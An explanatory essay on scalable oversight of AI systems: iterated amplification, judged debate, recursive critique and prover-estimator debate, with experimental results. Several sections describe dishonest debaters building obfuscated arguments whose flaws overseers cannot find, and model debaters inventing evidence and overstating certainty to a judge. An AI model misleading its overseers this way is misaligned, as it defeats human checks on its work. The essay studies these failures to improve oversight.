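People cannot judge all the work that AI systems may do for them. Few could tell whether a proposed economic policy is sound or whether a large computer network is secure, and waiting years to see the outcome would make training a model too slow. In recursive oversight, people supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems, and use AI help to check those systems too. Each level works from another level's output, so the final verdict might drift as content does when it passes along an agent chain.

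### Three ways to divide the work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. To compare two designs for a city's transport system, the person might ask what each would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and how often it would break down. The model then trains on the combined answers, which should be better than those it could give alone, and the improved model answers the next round of subquestions. The person can look at small parts of the material and never has to read all of it.

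*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes judged debate, in which two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that express passport service takes two weeks. If the question is about something too large for the judge to read, the debaters can reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues stress that debaters must not be able to fake these parts.

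In recursive critique, critics assess other critics' assessments. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a critic compares two answers to a question and gives its own answer. At the next level, another critic compares two such critiques, and so on.

| Proposal | What passes between levels | Who can consult the original evidence |
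|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Subquestions and their answers | The model sees all of it, the person only small parts |
| Judged debate | Statements for and against an answer | The debaters see all of it, the judge only what they reveal |
| Recursive critique | Answers and critiques | Every level sees the question, the answers and all earlier critiques |

### When would the verdict return to the prior?

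If all the levels of oversight share the same expectations, each receives only a summary of the level below, and there is no external check, the levels form a closed transmission chain. The verdict at the top then tends towards those shared expectations.

Soft ground might make a tunnel in one of the transport designs cost £500 million more than usual. If each of three levels of oversight passes on 80 per cent of the extra cost it is told about, the person at the top will hear of an extra £256 million. Few oversight schemes would have enough levels to reach the endpoint of a long chain, but three levels are enough to lose almost half of the warning.

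Shared expectations are likely in all three proposals. Amplification uses copies of one model, and Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the person who splits the questions. The opponents in a judged debate are normally copies too, so that neither is much stronger than the other. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using them would help less than it seems. A human judge has different expectations from a model, but people also tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion.

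The assumption that each level sees only a summary fits amplification best, because the person combines the subanswers without seeing how the model reached them. In the other two proposals, the judge or critic can read the whole exchange. But a judge who sees only selected passages depends on the debaters to choose the relevant ones.

Whether a recursive oversight scheme includes an external check depends on its design. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule mapped each of 64 items to another, and the model had to say where a given item led after up to 63 steps. The procedure splits a 20-step question into two ten-step questions, with the second starting where the first ends. For one-step questions, the rule itself always supplied the correct answer. The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers.

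Accuracy fell slightly with each level, since each answer relied on several from the level below. It could have fallen much further if some answers at the lowest level had been wrong. If every question needs two right answers from the level below, and the lowest level is right 99 per cent of the time, accuracy five levels up is 0.99³², or about 72 per cent. The experiment therefore supports amplification when the lowest level can look up the facts. It provides little evidence about a scheme in which a model answers from memory what similar tunnels cost. Christiano and colleagues also used a program to split all the questions, so they did not test whether people can divide real problems this way.

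### Opponents who are rewarded for finding errors

The theory of iterated learning assumes that each member of a chain combines what it receives with what it expects. A debater instead earns its reward by convincing the judge that the opponent is wrong. When one debater gives an answer that is expected but false, the other has a reason to look for evidence of the surprising truth. Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

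The judge still has a prior but applies it only once, instead of at every step. Suppose the judge gives the surprising answer a probability of 10 per cent. A debater then reveals a passage that is 100 times as likely to exist if that answer is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9, or a probability of about 92 per cent.

Errors can also become easier to find as a debate goes on. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than there really are. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points it out. They repeat the process on that half, and after about twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. By the same reasoning, Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited computing power could settle a very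 large class of problems, including perfect play in many board games, if both debaters argued optimally.

Another experiment tested debate without words, using images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the right digit won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not change them, so the judge saw only genuine evidence. Debate is harder when the judge has to take the debaters' word for the facts.

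The reply is also weaker when nothing can change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may keep believing a false opening statement whatever the other side says. Training would then reward debaters for opening with what the judge already believes. This would move the answers towards the judge's prior, even though the debaters never update on anything.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related worst case, in which the judge ignores the debaters. They then have no reason to be informative, and as long as they say nothing informative, the judge has no reason to listen. The verdict is the one the judge would have reached without a debate. Competition alone may therefore improve the verdict, but it does not guarantee an improvement.

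### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can only guess which.

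Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest side could often build a long argument with a flaw that an equally expert opponent could not find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that obfuscation may be an attractor in some settings, so debaters might learn it without anyone intending them to.

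Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, all 20 steps will be right, as they would be in an honest argument, and the judge has to rely on a prior about how often such arguments are sound. If the conclusion could be false only when at least a hundred steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find an error in an argument for a false conclusion at least 88 per cent of the time.

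Amplification is open to the same problem. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and a wrong answer to one of them can look just like a right one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered an earlier solution, a debate that an honest side can win with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, the debaters would have to explain how and why every part works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

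In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then chooses one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. Her gain for a right answer, or loss for a wrong one, is proportional to Bob's error. The protocol measures this error against Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims in the early rounds, and against a human judgement in the last round.

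Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob can say that one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He thereby rejects her conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time:

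0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding its flaw, as long as Alice cannot improve on his probabilities.

An honest Alice can win if she can split her claim into subclaims that she can answer correctly, and if the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some modest ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its thousand steps to be correct, ρ is 1,000.

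The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could exclude a surprising truth that depends on a long derivation. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

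Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The proof's upper limit on his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The limit also rises steeply with ρ and the number of rounds. A real estimator might need much less, but the guarantee is practical only for stable arguments that divide into few subclaims at a time.

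### When each person sees only a part

The research organisation Ought (2018) studied whether people could solve hard problems piece by piece. In its relay experiment, each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and solved four of the puzzles.

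No comparison group worked on the same puzzles alone, and some participants could not have solved them even with unlimited time, so the result does not measure what is lost by dividing the work. It does show how errors can persist. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle in turn, and one wrong line of code survived to the end. Participants could check a final answer on the puzzle website, but this did not tell them which line was wrong. Writing tests for separate parts of the problem was one of the strategies that seemed to help.

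Ought also had people split reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, into pieces. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, mostly because of the work of passing information around.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people judge arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. When participants judged the main claims without any supporting steps, they did no better than chance. With one or two levels of supporting steps, the groups could tell some true claims from false ones. A scheme whose members each see only a fragment can therefore do more than repeat their expectations, provided the fragments carry information about the facts.

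### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues first had people judge other people's work. They recruited 32 graduates and used 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese examinations. Accuracy rose at every level. In school mathematics, for example, people were right 66 per cent of the time when answering by themselves, 83 per cent when comparing two answers, and 91 per cent when comparing two critiques.

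Part of this gain comes from extra effort. One critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five answers. A majority vote among answers with the same total effort scored 82 per cent in mathematics. Critiques of critiques beat such votes by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the five examinations. They beat votes among critiques with the same total effort by only 1.6 points, or one question in 64.

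In the second experiment, the same people judged the work of two language models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and with 72 billion parameters. The questions came from the hardest part of the mathematics papers and from an English test for language students. These were the percentages of questions that people got right:

| Questions and model | Without help | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
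|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Almost all the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Across all four settings, people got 100 of 256 questions right without help, 159 when judging answers, 165 when judging critiques and 164 when judging critiques of critiques. Accuracy fell at the third level in three settings, but only by one to three questions each time, so the results do not show whether that level helps or harms.

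People didn't simply accept what the model wrote. On average, they were about five points more accurate than the answers or critiques they were judging, though only two points at the last level. This is encouraging because the models were better at these questions than the people were. But Wen and colleagues had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The second group includes the questions for which a model reliably predicts a falsehood, and a judge would have no correct attempt by the model to compare it with.

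When models judged models, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the first answers. Wen and colleagues found a likely reason by looking at harder questions separately. Qwen2.5 14B's critique was right 98 per cent of the time when both answers were right, 56 per cent (little better than chance) when only one was right, and 1 per cent when both were wrong.

With these rates, a critique can add very little. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. Two separate attempts are both right 9 per cent of the time, disagree in correctness 42 per cent of the time and are both wrong 49 per cent of the time. The critique will then be right in

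0.09 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.56 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.33

or 33 per cent of cases.

People may have done better because their mistakes differ from the model's and from one another's, but the experiments did not test this. People also had up to 20 minutes for each judgement. The models were from 2024 and did not reason at length before answering, so newer ones may be better at telling which of two conflicting answers is right.

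### Debates before a model judge

The first larger experiments on judged debate with language models gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a reading-comprehension test, and Wen and colleagues describe their findings as promising, but report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found limited benefits on a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues read the Kenton study more favourably, as evidence that a weak model can supervise stronger ones through debate.

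Chen and colleagues ran debates about whether an answer by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In the competitive version, two models argued for opposite verdicts. In the consensus version, they tried to agree. In a collaborative version of the researchers' own, each model supplied evidence that the other had missed and accepted its correct points, while a program checked that quotations matched the source exactly. These are average scores over ten runs, with the first model in each pair also acting as judge:

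| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The score, called F2, combines the share of mistakes that the judge found with the share of its alarms that were justified. It gives more weight to the first, so it favours a judge that flags many answers. If 60 per cent of the answers contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every answer would score 88. This makes competitive debate look worse than it was, since one debater always argued against raising an alarm. But competitive debate also did badly on a measure that weights both shares equally. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama,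 it scored 60 on that measure, compared with 75 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

In the transcripts, competing debaters invented evidence and exaggerated their certainty, and the judge often believed them, which may explain the result. The choice of judge also affected competitive debate, which scored nine points higher with Llama as judge than with GPT-4o-mini when the two debaters were the same. Collaborative debate's score barely changed.

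These results are better evidence about the risks of telling existing models to argue than about Irving and colleagues' proposal. In that proposal, training rewards the debaters for winning, and both may defend the same answer if they think it is right. Chen and colleagues assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong verdict.

Their theoretical case for collaboration also has limited scope, because it compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration and assumes that the collaborating models' goal is to inform the judge. Oversight has to work even when a model's goal is to mislead. Asking such a model to cooperate may not help, but the program that checked quotations would still catch invented quotations.

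### Building in corrections

A recursive oversight scheme can avoid a closed chain by letting every level consult the sources. In amplification, the model that answers the lowest subquestions should estimate a tunnel's cost from the tenders and geological surveys instead of recalling what tunnels usually cost. In debate, the judge should be able to open the quoted document and read the surrounding text, because a debater can mislead by quoting a genuine passage out of context.

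As in an agent pipeline, each level's answer should be checked before the next level incorporates it. Testing each subanswer also shows people where to look for an error, which the relay participants could not learn from a wrong final answer.

Some judgements should be independent of the work under review. On the harder questions, Qwen2.5 14B almost never recovered after reading two wrong answers. But Wen and colleagues had kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, so a fresh attempt without the earlier answers would have had roughly a one in ten chance or better of being correct. A judge can write down an answer before reading the critiques, and several judges can do so without consulting one another. Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among human judges. It is better still if at least one judge has evidence that the others lack.

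Developers should measure accuracy at every level, using questions with known answers, and report results separately for questions the model consistently gets wrong. They should also compare each additional level with a vote that uses the same amount of computation. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether a debate has settled. This helps in deciding when to stop but cannot replace checking against known answers.

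Such tests need many questions. With 64 questions, a score of 65 per cent has a standard error of six percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between levels in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Researchers who used different questions at each level would need about 1,400 per level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 65 to 70 per cent. Using the same questions at every level would usually reduce that number.
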